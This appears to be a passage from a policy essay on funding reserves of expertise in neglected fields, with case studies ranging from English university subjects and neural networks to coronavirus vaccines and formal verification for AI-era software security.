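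It is disputed whether urgent projects produce that much more. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord agrees that work aimed at an early arrival of advanced AI has advantages, such as being more concrete and more neglected, but he still wants a balanced portfolio. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* points out that a slower arrival probably gives institutions a better chance to respond well. If so, when AI arrives slowly enough for a reserve of experts to become useful, those experts are also more likely to find someone able to use their advice.

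*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models the choice as one made by a single funder who controls the whole budget and sets yearly spending on research and on gaining influence. Real funders each control only part of the money, so each may leave the others to maintain the reserve, just as AI companies can.

Others object that nobody can predict which field will matter. This is Ord's nearsightedness again, and it is a good argument against concentrating on one field. Suppose there are ten fields with 20 experts each, 180 extra experts to distribute, and an equal chance that each field will be the only one needed. Putting all 180 into one field saves 10.3 years if the guess is right and nothing if it is wrong, or about one year on average. Putting 18 into each field saves 2.9 years whichever one turns out to matter. Uncertainty about the field therefore favours many small groups,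 although a group that is too small can't sustain a seminar or survive two resignations. Spreading experts this way also assumes that someone can list the ten fields, and none of the groups will help with a field that nobody thought of.

It is harder to answer the objection that experts without real problems lose their edge. RAND considered what idle submarine designers could do:

- upgrade the existing class,
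- design conventional submarines,
- draw up designs that nobody would build,
- work on other kinds of ship, or
- collaborate with allies.

It concluded that even a combination of these might not preserve skills as well as designing a new class would. Upgrades, for example, rarely change the basic shape of the hull.

RAND preferred bringing the real design work forward. If the Navy started the next design in 2009 and spread it over twenty years, it would need almost no idle staff. The labour bill at Electric Boat would fall to about $2.9 billion, 17 per cent less than under the cheapest fifteen-year plan. But the design could be out of date by the time the first submarine is launched.

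Researchers are easier to keep busy than submarine designers, because they can work on many open problems without a shipyard. They can also do work for other employers. If those employers pay for half of their time, *C* halves, and so does the threshold for *B*. But the group may gradually shift to those employers' problems and stop practising the skill that the reserve was meant to keep.

### Full and partial reserves

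A reserve can pass the break-even test and still be too big. Suppose each year of earlier readiness is worth $50 million and the yearly chance of demand is 10 per cent. The simple growth model then gives these results, compared with a field of 20:

| Experts kept | Extra cost per year | Years saved | Expected benefit per year | Net gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $8 million | 4.9 | $24.6 million | $16.6 million |
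| 110 | $18 million | 7.6 | $38.2 million | $20.2 million |
| 200 | $36 million | 10.3 | $51.6 million | $15.6 million |

The full reserve of 200 experts is worth more than it costs, but the last 90 cost $18 million a year and add only about $13 million of benefit. The best size here is about 112. If a year of earlier readiness is worth only $20 million, the full reserve is no longer worth its cost, but the core of 60 still is. Schank, Riposo and colleagues (2005) gave British submarine planners similar advice in *The United Kingdom’s Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1*, recommending that they keep a core of designers through periods of low demand and work towards collaboration with other countries.

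Tools and teaching material work differently, by helping each expert train others faster. Suppose four people, at $800,000 a year, maintain the software and keep the courses up to date, and this cuts the time an expert needs to train a successor from three years to two and a half. The field's annual growth rises from 25 to about 32 per cent, and a field of 20 reaches 1,000 in 14.2 years instead of 17.5. If there is also a core of 60 experts, the time falls to 10.2 years. This combination saves about seven-tenths as much time as the full reserve, for a quarter of the cost. Without a core, the tools and material lose most of their value, since somebody has to teach from them and notice when they are wrong.

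Paying specialists in neighbouring fields for part of their time is cheaper still. For $2 million a year, a funder could pay 100 of them to spend a tenth of their time attending workshops and working on an occasional problem. If 40 of them moved into the field when demand rose, it would start from 60 people, just as it would with the core. But they might not move if their employers need them at the same time, and those who do may not be ready to supervise others after spending only a tenth of their time on the subject.

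The case for a full reserve is strongest when many experts are needed at once. In the table, each year of earlier readiness has equal value, which favors a small group that can grow. But if a treaty needed 200 competent inspectors in its first month, a core of 60 would leave most of the posts empty and could not train the rest in time.

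## How have governments, universities and funders kept deserted fields alive, and did it work?

Few funders have tried to keep experts in reserve for a need that might never arise, but several have paid to keep unpopular subjects going. England did so with a published list of subjects, a budget and an evaluation.

By 2005 English universities had closed a number of important departments in chemistry, physics, mathematics and engineering, and the number of students choosing science had been falling for several years. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee warned in *Strategic Science Provision in English Universities* that if the closures continued unchecked, universities might struggle to cope when demand returned, because a university that has dismantled its laboratories can't teach extra chemistry students in the year they apply.

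In December 2004 the education secretary asked the Higher Education Funding Council for England (HEFCE), which distributed public money to universities, whether any subjects of national importance needed help. He said he wasn't looking for new initiatives or a bid for extra money, but within four years HEFCE had committed about £350 million.

### How England chose its subjects

HEFCE set up an advisory group under Sir Gareth Roberts. The group's report, *Strategically important and vulnerable subjects* (HEFCE, 2005), treats a subject as strategic if it supplies vital research or specialist graduates now, or if there is a "substantiated prediction" that the economy, society or government will need them later.

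The second criterion comes close to describing a reserve, but it is hard to meet. A field with a 5 per cent chance each year of being urgently needed could be well worth keeping under the break-even rule, yet nobody could substantiate a prediction that the need will arise.

The group recognised two kinds of vulnerability. Some subjects depended on small specialist colleges, which a change in funding or student demand could easily ruin. Others had a mismatch at some point between school-leavers, university teaching and research, and the employers or government departments that needed the results. A subject was not vulnerable just because it was small or a department had closed. When the University of East Anglia closed its physics school, for example, HEFCE gave the University of Bath £186,000 towards laboratories for the staff who moved there. Durham's closure of its East Asian Studies department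 got a lot of publicity, while new investment in the same area at Nottingham and Bristol went largely unnoticed.

The group's main choices were

- science, technology, engineering and mathematics,
- modern foreign languages,
- area studies (the study of particular world regions) with the less commonly taught languages that go with them,
- quantitative social science, and
- land-based studies, such as agriculture.

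It took computing skills off the government's draft list because it found them strategic but saw no sign that they were vulnerable.

HEFCE was supposed to find out where the mismatch lay before spending anything. Extra university places wouldn't help if school-leavers didn't want them, nor would a campaign in schools if the nearby departments had closed. The group expected an informed market to sustain physics, chemistry and engineering, with some help in attracting students. It thought Japanese, Chinese and Arabic might need more direct support, because their diplomatic and cultural value does little to make students enrol.

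It also advised against inviting all universities to bid for money at once. An earlier programme for Chinese studies had done this, and an evaluation found that it could lead universities to expand too far by reducing the risk of new ventures. The sudden demand for staff and the rapid increase in student places made departments hard to manage. The supply of supervisors is again the limit, because if twenty universities win grants in a field with thirty qualified teachers, they will mostly hire from one another.

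The group thought one or two national centres would be enough for the rarest languages, though it noted that an isolated centre is harder to sustain than one alongside related subjects. In 2002–03, about 25 institutions had some 800 undergraduates in Russian and East European studies between them, or roughly 32 each. Some minority languages had few or no research students who could eventually replace their teachers.

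### What the money paid for

The programme grew quickly. HEFCE put its commitments at about £160 million in October 2006, and two years later HEFCE's *Future brighter for science and other key vulnerable subjects* gave a total of more than £350 million over seven years, on top of normal funding:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Very high-cost science subjects | £100 million |
| Protection from a cut to funding for second qualifications | £96 million |
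| Attracting students and building capacity in science, engineering and mathematics | £76 million |
| Languages | £36 million |
| Extra student places in science, engineering and mathematics | £29 million |
| Quantitative social science, land-based studies and Open University projects | £8 million |

HEFCE used the £96 million in the second row to shield the listed subjects from the effects of the government's decision to withdraw funding for students who already held a qualification at the same level or a higher one. More than a quarter of the headline sum therefore offset another public policy and did not fund an expansion, though it may have been well spent.

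The payments for costly subjects began in 2007, according to the Engineering Professors' Council's *HEFCE support for very high cost subjects*. They went to universities for teaching chemistry, physics, chemical engineering, and mineral, metallurgy and materials engineering. The Higher Education Funding Council for England (HEFCE) reasoned that campaigns in schools take years to produce students, and departments had to survive until then. A department could use the money to cover a deficit without inventing a new project.

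The Royal Society of Chemistry's *The Finances of Chemistry* points out a flaw in this funding. HEFCE capped the total, so the amount per student fell as departments recruited more students. A fixed sum divided among the chemistry and physics undergraduates of 2009–10 would have provided about 10 per cent less per student than in 2006–07. The society still considered the funding vital to departments' finances.

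Short grants funded most of the work in schools. HEFCE's *Strategically Important and Vulnerable Subjects* (2006) lists £3.6 million over two years for chemistry, about £1.8 million over two years for physics and £3.3 million over three years for mathematics. These were pilots, and HEFCE later combined the science projects into a national programme. A programme to encourage language study had £4.5 million over four years.

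The area studies centres came closest to maintaining research capacity. HEFCE promised them £11.8 million over five years, and research councils and the Scottish funding council added £14.8 million. The centres specialised in the Arab world, China and Japan, eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Their grants paid for master's and doctoral students, fellowships for academics, language training and collaboration. The language training was open to staff and postgraduates in the arts, humanities or social sciences at any British university, so an economist could learn Arabic without leaving economics.

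Another scheme preserved the practical skill of experimenting on living animals. Research councils, funding councils and the drug companies Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline put £12 million into research and training, including £4 million from the Higher Education Funding Council for England (HEFCE). Employers contributed because they expected to hire the people trained. Such partners would be much harder to recruit for a scheme that kept experts in reserve for an unlikely need.

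Some of HEFCE's most useful interventions cost very little. It asked universities to tell it early if they were thinking of closing a department in a listed subject. When Exeter decided to close its chemistry department, HEFCE moved 62 student places to Bath and Bristol for about £320,000. Exeter's vice-chancellor said this increased the number of funded chemistry places in the region. HEFCE also gave the Open University and twelve partners £2.2 million over five years to try out shared teaching, including a study of whether universities could develop courses in Arabic and Mandarin together. A shared course could keep a subject available at a university where only a few students take it, as long as somebody there can teach it.

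### Did more people study the subjects?

HEFCE's *Strategically Important and Vulnerable Subjects* (2011) gives undergraduate numbers from before and during the programme. They are full-time equivalents, so two half-time students count as one. The last column compares 2009–10 with 2004–05, the year before the programme began.

| Subject | 1999–2000 | 2004–05 | 2009–10 | Change since 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
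| Chemistry | 12,895 | 10,458 | 14,283 | +37% |
| Mathematics | 21,782 | 21,329 | 25,236 | +18% |
| Physics | 9,341 | 9,337 | 10,515 | +13% |
| Modern languages | 24,853 | 26,886 | 27,185 | +1% |
| Engineering and technology | 74,176 | 72,830 | 72,748 | 0% |
| These five together | 143,046 | 140,841 | 149,967 | +6% |
| All subjects | 888,034 | 1,019,458 | 1,073,476 | +5% |

Chemistry did very well, but the five subjects together only just kept pace with the rest of higher education. Their share of all undergraduates fell from 16.1 to 13.8 per cent before the programme and had recovered only to 14.0 per cent by 2009–10.

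The programme also can't have started the recoveries in chemistry and mathematics, because both began before its projects in those subjects were approved. Chemistry numbers rose by 15 per cent in 2005–06, but HEFCE did not approve the main chemistry outreach project until March 2006, when that year's students were already enrolled. Applications to study mathematics rose by 52 per cent between 2002–03 and 2005–06, and the mathematics project was not approved until June 2006. The programme may have prolonged both recoveries.

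The science and technology subjects outside these five are a rough comparison group. Their numbers fell by 0.3 per cent between 2004–05 and 2009–10, while the supported sciences grew by 7.7 per cent. This is mildly encouraging, but HEFCE had picked its subjects partly because they were doing badly, and anything chosen at a low point tends to improve with or without help.

Undergraduate numbers are also a poor measure of research capacity, which depends more on doctoral students. Between 2002–03 and 2009–10, the number of international research students in the supported sciences and mathematics rose by 23 per cent, while the number from the UK fell by 2 per cent. International students can stay and become supervisors, but the 2011 advisory group warned that a drop in overseas recruitment could threaten courses, whole disciplines and the country's supply of people with advanced skills.

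The figures for Asian and African languages look better. When the area studies centres started in 2006–07, these languages had 135 research students from the UK. Three years later they had 190, while the number in European languages had slipped from 585 to 560. The comparison is imperfect because the centres also covered eastern Europe, and the rise could have other causes. Still, student numbers rose in a part of the programme that funded doctoral training directly for five years.

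### What the evaluation could establish

HEFCE hired a consultancy, Curtis+Cartwright, to evaluate its work from 2005 to 2010. Announcing the findings, HEFCE (2011) reported that universities would probably not have sustained these subjects to the same extent without the programme. Vice-chancellors thought it had helped the finances of important departments and raised staff morale. The evaluators also credited it with improving collaboration and adding to knowledge about why subjects become vulnerable and which remedies work.

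These judgements about what would have happened without the money rest at least partly on the views of people whose universities received it. They could still be right, since a vice-chancellor is in a good position to know whether a payment saved a department, and HEFCE could trace what happened to students and staff after a closure. It is much harder to tell whether a teenager chose physics because of a project in her school, better careers advice or a change in fashion.

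The 2011 advisory group considered the individual projects good value and the support for university provision particularly effective, but found it difficult to isolate the effect of spending on student demand. It was also unsure whether HEFCE had dealt with the root causes of vulnerability, which it identified as student demand and attainment, universities' priorities, and public funding. It suggested that the programme's influence may have come largely from encouraging universities to keep these subjects while the whole system was growing. If so, the same encouragement might do little when budgets are shrinking and a reserve of expertise most needs protection.

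### How the list came to an end

HEFCE reviewed the policy repeatedly. In 2008 it accepted advice that land-based studies were no longer vulnerable and dropped them. Its advisers also agreed that government should decide which subjects were strategic and HEFCE should judge which were vulnerable. This gave the programme a way to stop funding subjects that no longer needed help, which the break-even rule requires. A further review in 2009, whose findings HEFCE announced the following March, found a generally positive trend in graduate numbers but also that demand for graduates in these subjects is hard to forecast accurately. Employers kept asking for more science and engineering graduates, but they also cared about graduates' universities and general abilities.

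From 2012 the government replaced much of the teaching grant with higher tuition fees backed by student loans, and expected student choice to determine what universities taught. In theory, when employers need a subject, they pay its graduates more, students notice, and universities expand to meet the demand. The 2011 advisory group listed several reasons this might fail, including poor information and the delay between choosing a course and looking for a job. A reserve has a more basic problem, because the need has not yet arrived, so there is no higher salary for students to notice.

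HEFCE nevertheless started from student choice and planned to intervene only in exceptional cases. HEFCE (2012) said it might do so where there was significant evidence that a subject's availability was at risk and evidence that the subject was strategically important. After consulting on this approach, it went ahead as planned, according to HEFCE's *Student number controls and teaching funding in 2013-14 and beyond* (2012). Edwards (2013), in *Future funding of strategically important and vulnerable subjects and Masters programmes*, told a meeting of engineering professors that by April 2013 HEFCE no longer kept a single list of subjects. The extra £23 million for very costly subjects continued.

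HEFCE gave up the list after about seven years, about the time it takes to complete a three-year degree and then a four-year doctorate. The payments for very costly subjects continued after that, as a separate allocation on top of HEFCE's standard funding for expensive subjects.

### Neural networks out of fashion

Organisations other than governments can also support a deserted field, and their money doesn't have to cover salaries. Neural networks were unpopular in machine learning in the early 2000s, when many researchers preferred methods that were easier to analyse. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which brings together small international groups of researchers, began a programme on neural networks under Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. Its members included Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Yann LeCun in New York, along with researchers who studied the brain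 and perception.

The members already had university posts. The programme mainly added a reason to meet regularly, modest research support, and summer schools where students could learn from several of the field's few experts at once. Such contact was valuable, as it was for the laser builders Collins studied, because training neural networks then involved many tricks that worked for reasons nobody could fully explain, and people picked them up from one another.

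The results came within a decade. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. In a 2015 review in *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that researchers the institute had brought together revived interest in deep networks around 2006. They were describing their own group, which is a reason to discount their claim a little.

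The field would probably have survived without the programme. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland worked on neural networks throughout the same period, and its networks were winning image-recognition contests by 2011. The 2012 victory also depended on more than a million labelled images and on graphics processors that companies had developed for video games. Both would have existed anyway, and someone was then likely to try a large network on them. The programme more plausibly helped the field grow faster, because Toronto, Montreal and New York had experienced supervisors and trained students when companies suddenly wanted neural network researchers after 2012.

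### Coronaviruses between epidemics

The case for keeping people at work between emergencies is stronger in virology, because one can trace specific findings to the vaccines that used them. SARS, a coronavirus disease, killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003 and then disappeared. Interest and funding rose after the outbreak and fell when the disease didn't return, until another coronavirus disease, MERS, appeared in 2012.

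Some groups, including Ralph Baric's at the University of North Carolina and Mark Denison's at Vanderbilt University, kept working on coronaviruses throughout. Other researchers, such as Barney Graham at the US National Institutes of Health and the structural biologist Jason McLellan, came to coronaviruses after working on a different respiratory virus, whose surface protein changes shape when the virus infects a cell. They had found a way to lock the protein in its earlier shape, which makes a vaccine more effective.

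After MERS appeared, they and their collaborators applied the idea to the coronavirus spike protein. In 2017 they reported that replacing two of the spike's building blocks with a stiffer one, proline, held it in its original shape. The Moderna, Pfizer–BioNTech, Johnson & Johnson and Novavax vaccines against COVID-19 all used this change. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days after the virus's genome was published in January 2020 and gave the first volunteer a dose in mid-March. The Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine didn't use the two prolines, but the Oxford group had already tested in people a MERS vaccine based on the same harmless carrier virus.

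Coronavirus funding explains only part of this speed. The messenger-RNA technology in two of the vaccines came from a separate line of research, and the method of stabilising the protein was first developed for another virus. This supports funding neighbouring fields as well as the one expected to matter. But adapting the stabilising method to coronaviruses took years of work on them, and that work was finished before anybody needed it.

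Research grants supported Peter Hotez and his colleagues in Texas while they developed a vaccine against SARS, but no funder was responsible for the expensive next step of testing it in people. The vaccine was ready for human trials by about 2016, but the group could not find anyone to pay for them. Hotez told Congress in March 2020 that if the trials had been done, the world might have had a vaccine much closer to use.

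### Languages needed in 2001

The United States had maintained a reserve of language expertise for more than forty years before the attacks of September 2001 tested it. Congress responded to the Soviet launch of Sputnik by passing the National Defense Education Act in 1958. Title VI of the act funded university centres for foreign languages and area studies, as well as graduate fellowships. Its explicit purpose was to ensure the country had expertise that ordinary student demand would not produce.

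There were far too few translators and interpreters in the languages needed most. GAO reported in January 2002 that the US Army had filled only 42 of its 84 posts for Arabic and 13 of 40 for Persian. According to the Modern Language Association's surveys, the number of students taking Arabic at American colleges rose from about 5,500 in 1998 to about 10,600 in 2002. The new students needed teachers, and the existing centres were an obvious place to find them. The reserve may have worked in that respect, even though students who were beginners in 2002 could not help the Army that year.

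The shortfall doesn't prove that Title VI failed, because the centres paid for expertise in universities, and a graduate who spoke good Arabic was free to become a historian or work for a bank. The Army's vacancies also depended on pay, security clearance and how it recruited. Congress took a more direct approach in 1991, when it created a separate programme that gave scholarships to students who agreed to work for the federal government for a time afterwards.

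Congress responded to the attacks by raising the budget for Title VI and a related overseas programme by about a quarter, to nearly $100 million. It later asked the National Research Council to find out what the programmes had achieved. The council's 2007 report, *International Education and Foreign Languages*, recognised their part in teaching languages that few universities would otherwise offer, but could not determine how well they had met most of their aims because the government had not collected the necessary data. One official measure of students' progress was their own rating of how well they spoke the language, and too few students had been tested to show how many competent speakers Title VI had produced in almost half a century.

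### The fields nobody remembers

Deep learning and the COVID-19 vaccines are famous because the fields behind them turned out to matter. People looking for examples of patient funding will therefore find these first, and will rarely find a small field that a foundation supported for twenty years until its last professor retired.

Suppose a funder maintains ten fields, each with a 5 per cent chance every year of being needed. Each field has a 60 per cent chance of going unused for a decade, so after ten years about four will have been needed and six will not. If historians write only about the four, patient funding will seem always to work. But it would be just as wrong to count the other six as mistakes, because each may have passed the break-even test.

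Even the four successes are weak evidence of what the funding achieved unless they are compared with similar fields that received none. Some of those fields will have died out and been missed, which supports the case for funding. Others will have survived on teaching income or because researchers refused to change subject. Schmidhuber's group, for example, suggests that part of what the Canadian programme is praised for would have happened anyway.

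The English programme avoids some of the problem because HEFCE published its list in advance, so the record includes engineering and modern languages as well as chemistry, even though their numbers barely moved. A funder starting a reserve today could also publish its list in advance, and could record the promising fields it decided not to support.

Four cases with such uneven evidence can support only tentative conclusions. Funding seems to have worked best when it paid experienced people to train students and meet one another while they worked on real problems. The area studies centres, Hinton's group and the virologists who moved on to MERS all fit this pattern. They also avoided the problem RAND feared for idle submarine designers, because they didn't have to invent work to stay in practice. In Hinton's case, universities were already paying the salaries, so a small amount of extra money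 achieved a lot.

The better results also came from longer-lasting support. The area studies grants ran for five years, and the neural network programme had been running for eight when its members won the contest. HEFCE's two-year school projects may also have worked, but they ended or were absorbed into something larger before anyone could tell.

The most common weakness was that experts were available but not put to use. Hotez's group had a vaccine candidate but no money for trials, and the Army had unfilled posts even though American universities had Arabic teachers. A reserve of AI safety specialists could fail in the same way if a regulator has no posts for them or an AI company won't give them access to its models. Arranging posts and access in advance would cost little compared with training the specialists.

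## Was formal verification ready when AI created demand for it?

Formal verification was ready on a small scale. When AI raised demand for it in 2025 and 2026, the field already had working tools and a demonstration in which verified software kept professional hackers from taking over a helicopter. But the field had too few people to repeat that widely, and most of its tools were designed for humans to write the proofs.

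### One verified kernel

The seL4 kernel shows what the work involves. A kernel is the core of an operating system, and a flaw in it can expose every program running on top. In 2004 three researchers in Australia, Gernot Heiser, Kevin Elphinstone and Gerwin Klein, set out to build a provably correct kernel at most 10 per cent slower than the fastest of its day, according to seL4's *History*.

Their team described the kernel three times, as an abstract specification, as a detailed design that could run as a program, and as 8,700 lines of C code. Using the proof assistant Isabelle, they proved that the C code could do only what the design allowed, and that the design could do only what the specification allowed. Much of the work went into invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every operation. One invariant is that a reference to an object in memory always leads to an object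 of the expected type. The team proved more than 150 of these. They marked each unproved theorem with the word "sorry", and removed the last "sorry" on 29 July 2009.

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the proof was 200,000 lines long and the whole project took about 25 person-years. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C code and left out the start-up code and a small amount of assembly language. In its slides, NICTA (2009), the public research centre where the group worked, attributed about ten of the person-years to general methods and tools, and estimated that a second verification of this kind would take six. Testing had found 16 bugs, and verification found 160 more in the C code and about 300 in the design and specification.

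The slides also compare the project's $6 million cost with $87 million for a conventional high-level security certification. The larger figure is a rough estimate based on an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code.

### Who paid for the field

Most software companies had little reason to pay for formal verification, since the harm from bugs falls mainly on users. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) lists scarce experts, slow proofs, late product launches and some loss of speed among the obstacles.

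Chip makers had a stronger motive, because they can't easily correct a circuit after selling it. In the mid-1990s Intel took a charge of $475 million over Pentium processors that divided some numbers wrongly. Its rival AMD worked with the developers of the ACL2 proof tool to verify the division routine in its next processor. Aircraft makers already had to satisfy demanding safety certifiers. In 2003 French researchers used an automatic analyser to show that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340 was free of a large class of programming errors.

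Public research institutes and universities maintained the more ambitious methods. Xavier Leroy, at the French institute Inria, built CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run). Fisher and colleagues report that this took three person-years, though another estimate is six. The proof assistants also came largely from academic groups, though Lean began at Microsoft Research in 2013. Volunteers have since written more than a million lines of mathematics in Lean. For Rocq, then called Coq, authors from 14 institutions produced a free interactive textbook, so newcomers could start learning it without knowing an expert.

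The US military's research agency, DARPA, paid for the most convincing test. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, HACMS, received $23.9 million in fiscal year 2014 and $24 million in 2015, and DARPA requested $34.5 million for 2016, according to its *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2015). A team of professional hackers spent six weeks attacking the programme's vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. Researchers then rebuilt much of the software on a small quadcopter. The hackers had another six weeks to attack it, with all the source code, and could not break in.

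In the second, harder phase, the researchers used seL4 to separate a helicopter's essential software from an ordinary Linux system that ran a camera application, and did the same on the quadcopter. They gave the hackers full administrator control of the Linux side. The hackers could destroy the camera application but could not get out of their partition or disturb the flight.

Fisher and colleagues write that the existence of seL4 and CompCert was crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS. The defence money therefore depended on work that public institutes in Australia and France had already supported for years.

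DARPA has continued to fund wider use of formal verification. BAE Systems (2024) announced a $6 million contract under a programme to make the tools easier to use. Supply Chain Connect's *DARPA Rolls Out New Software Systems Accelerator Program* describes DARPA's offer to pay for attacks on a system before and after its owners strengthen it. DARPA (2025) claims that its tools can prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities across nearly all military systems. This claim is much stronger than the HACMS results support, since HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct.

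Technology companies mostly adopted lighter methods. Amazon's cloud engineers used model checking, in which a computer searches the possible states of a simplified design for errors. They did so because events that testers would call one in a million happen every second on systems as large as Amazon's. Facebook built a tool that checked each programmer's changes in under ten minutes, but it could rule out only a few kinds of bug.

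Nobody has a good count of how many people this money supported. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 study that put the number of formal-methods experts worldwide below 5,000. Kleppmann's wild guess of a few hundred covers only people who can write proofs like seL4's, so both figures could be right.

### The team that CSIRO dropped

Australia's national research agency, CSIRO, absorbed NICTA in 2015 and disbanded the seL4 group in 2021. A spokesperson called formal methods a mature area that was "now well supported outside the organisation", according to iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*. Sadler's *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped* (2021) reports that the chief executive did not think it feasible to build a business on the research in Australia, and that the research didn't fit the agency's new focus on AI.

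Outside support was more limited than the spokesperson implied. iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline* reported that the University of New South Wales funded the group within two weeks, but only for six months. The news site InnovationAus counted more than a dozen team members at CSIRO and a similar number at the university, and expected several of the core team to leave. Some experts founded Proofcraft, a company that sells verification services, and others joined a start-up building on seL4. The university group carried on, and Trustworthy Systems says a grant from the Australian Research Council made a later extension of the proofs possible.

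Most of the expertise seems to have survived, because a university already employed half of the team and anyone could use the code for free. But it was nearly lost when CSIRO stopped funding its fifteen researchers so that it could concentrate on AI, about four years before AI made their skills much more valuable. Keeping them would have cost about A$3 million a year, at a guess of A$200,000 each.

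### Why demand rose

AI agents began producing code faster than people could check it. Nora Ammann runs a verification programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research. In the May 2026 revision of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, she claims that agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. In her more modest example, an AI model rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, which would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

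AI also made it easier to attack software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes an espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group probably used an AI coding agent. The essay attributes 70 per cent of security vulnerabilities to mistakes in how programs use memory, and proofs can rule out such mistakes.

*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, an August 2026 post by a formal-methods researcher, predicts that a teenager with a few hundred dollars may soon be able to match the attacks a state could mount in 2018. Defenders may respond slowly. Hospitals, for instance, can't always update a medical device without a regulator's approval. Some cryptographers think AI will help defenders more than attackers, but several philanthropic organisations were worried enough to ask the researcher how to quickly spend money on formal methods.

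### Who could lead an expansion

The post's answer begins with a shortage of leaders. The author thinks the most senior people in the field would be nearly impossible to hire soon, since many doubt that AI will help and some fear for their reputations if a project produces sloppy research. The author's list of these people includes Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS. By November 2025, however, ARIA had already recruited her as its next chief executive, so a senior expert will sometimes move, at least to run a national agency.

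The author would rather approach successful professors and industry researchers in mid-career, but the professors have students, teaching and tenure decisions to consider, and a funder might have to make a large donation to the university to free one. New professors would risk not getting tenure. Doctoral students could start sooner but lack the experience and connections. Mathematicians are another possibility, but they are used to deep proofs from a few axioms, whereas security work needs many shallow proofs about particular systems.

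The post proposes seven programmes:

- an international fellowship with sites on several continents,
- a seasonal school to teach AI to formal-methods researchers,
- an online course of two or three months for software engineers,
- competitions in building software that resists attack,
- teams of engineers who go to companies and cities and strengthen their systems,
- libraries of specifications that many projects can reuse, and
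- rewards for finding errors in the verification tools themselves.

The post gives no costs, numbers of trainees or order of priority. The first three programmes would also draw on the same mid-career people whom the author wants as leaders, so the supervision limit applies to the whole plan. The school for existing researchers seems likely to produce results soonest, because those researchers already know how to judge a proof. The author warns that novices will struggle to tell a valuable proof from a worthless AI-generated one. Adam Chlipala, one of the professors the post names, replied that funders should also consider ordinary university research groups.

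A new institute at Carnegie Mellon University adds some training capacity. It is funded by the US National Science Foundation and the Simons Foundation, and will help mathematicians use AI and proof software and run summer schools and workshops, according to the university's *New NSF Institute at CMU Will Help Mathematicians Harness AI*. Its director, Jeremy Avigad, says it will concentrate on the mathematical side. It should produce more people who are comfortable with proof assistants, but they would still have to learn about security. The institute is only a three-year pilot, which is shorter than a typical doctorate.

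### Safeguarded AI

ARIA made the largest attempt to connect formal verification with AI safety. Its Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million, and ARIA (2024) opened it with a £3.5 million call for theoretical work. David Dalrymple, its first director, wanted to replace tests of AI systems with mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, asks for a proof that

P(harm | *C*) ≤ *p* for every *C* in *I*

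where *I* is the set of all plausible starting conditions, which may be infinite, and *p* is the highest risk that people have agreed to accept. One of his examples requires the chance that an AI controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing to be below 1 in 10,000.

The proof would come from a "gatekeeper" built out of AI systems. Some would help human experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as a power grid, and a specification of what counts as safe. Others would search for a proof that an AI controller met the specification. A small, separately verified program would check the proof, so nobody would need to trust the systems that found it. A modified training process would make the controller easier to verify. Operators would deploy the controller only if the proof passed.

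Dalrymple's highest hope was to show that the world could use superhuman AI only inside such systems, still gain more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI, and make unrestricted use safe within 15 years. In his simplified model, governments and companies would then have reason to agree to the plan.

The programme had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA planned to give £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to a single non-profit organisation for the machine learning part. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* records that the agency funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals. The agency then cancelled the competition shortly before it closed.

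Dalrymple gives his reasons in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each of the last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon acquire many of the skills the £18 million was meant to develop, and that ARIA would probably have rejected all the applicants. A colleague asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed in the next call.

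ARIA moved the £18 million into tools. Existing proof software is designed for people working on text files, while ARIA wants software that many AI agents can use at once, with a shared database that accepts a claim only if it comes with a valid proof. It also wants better ways for people to examine specifications, since proof-checking would not catch a mistake there. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers is now less likely to come in time, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI.

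In September 2026 ARIA opened a rolling call, starting with cybersecurity, for teams to build verified software in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking the results.

The decision was sensible if Dalrymple's forecast was right, and £18 million is very little compared with what AI companies spend on training models. But it also meant Britain did not get an organisation where machine-learning researchers and verification experts would have worked together. The programme ends in late 2027, about three and a half years after it began, and Ammann lists who will maintain the tools afterwards as an unresolved question.

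### What the tools could handle

Formal methods developed when proofs took a lot of work. According to the August post, researchers chose problems that a computer could solve automatically or that one doctoral student could finish in a year, which ruled out verifying large existing programs.

The essay on cyber resilience estimates how far AI might change this. Limited evidence suggests that the work needed for a proof grows with the square of the program's size. Taking seL4 as the reference, at 20 person-years for 10,000 lines, a program of *n* lines needs

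20 × (*n*/10,000)² ÷ *s*

person-years, where *s* is the speed-up from AI. A program of 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years without AI and 200 with a tenfold speed-up. That would keep forty people busy for five years, and forty is more than the whole seL4 group in 2021. Because of the square, a tenfold speed-up makes the largest feasible program only about three times larger. Linux, at 40 million lines, is far out of reach.

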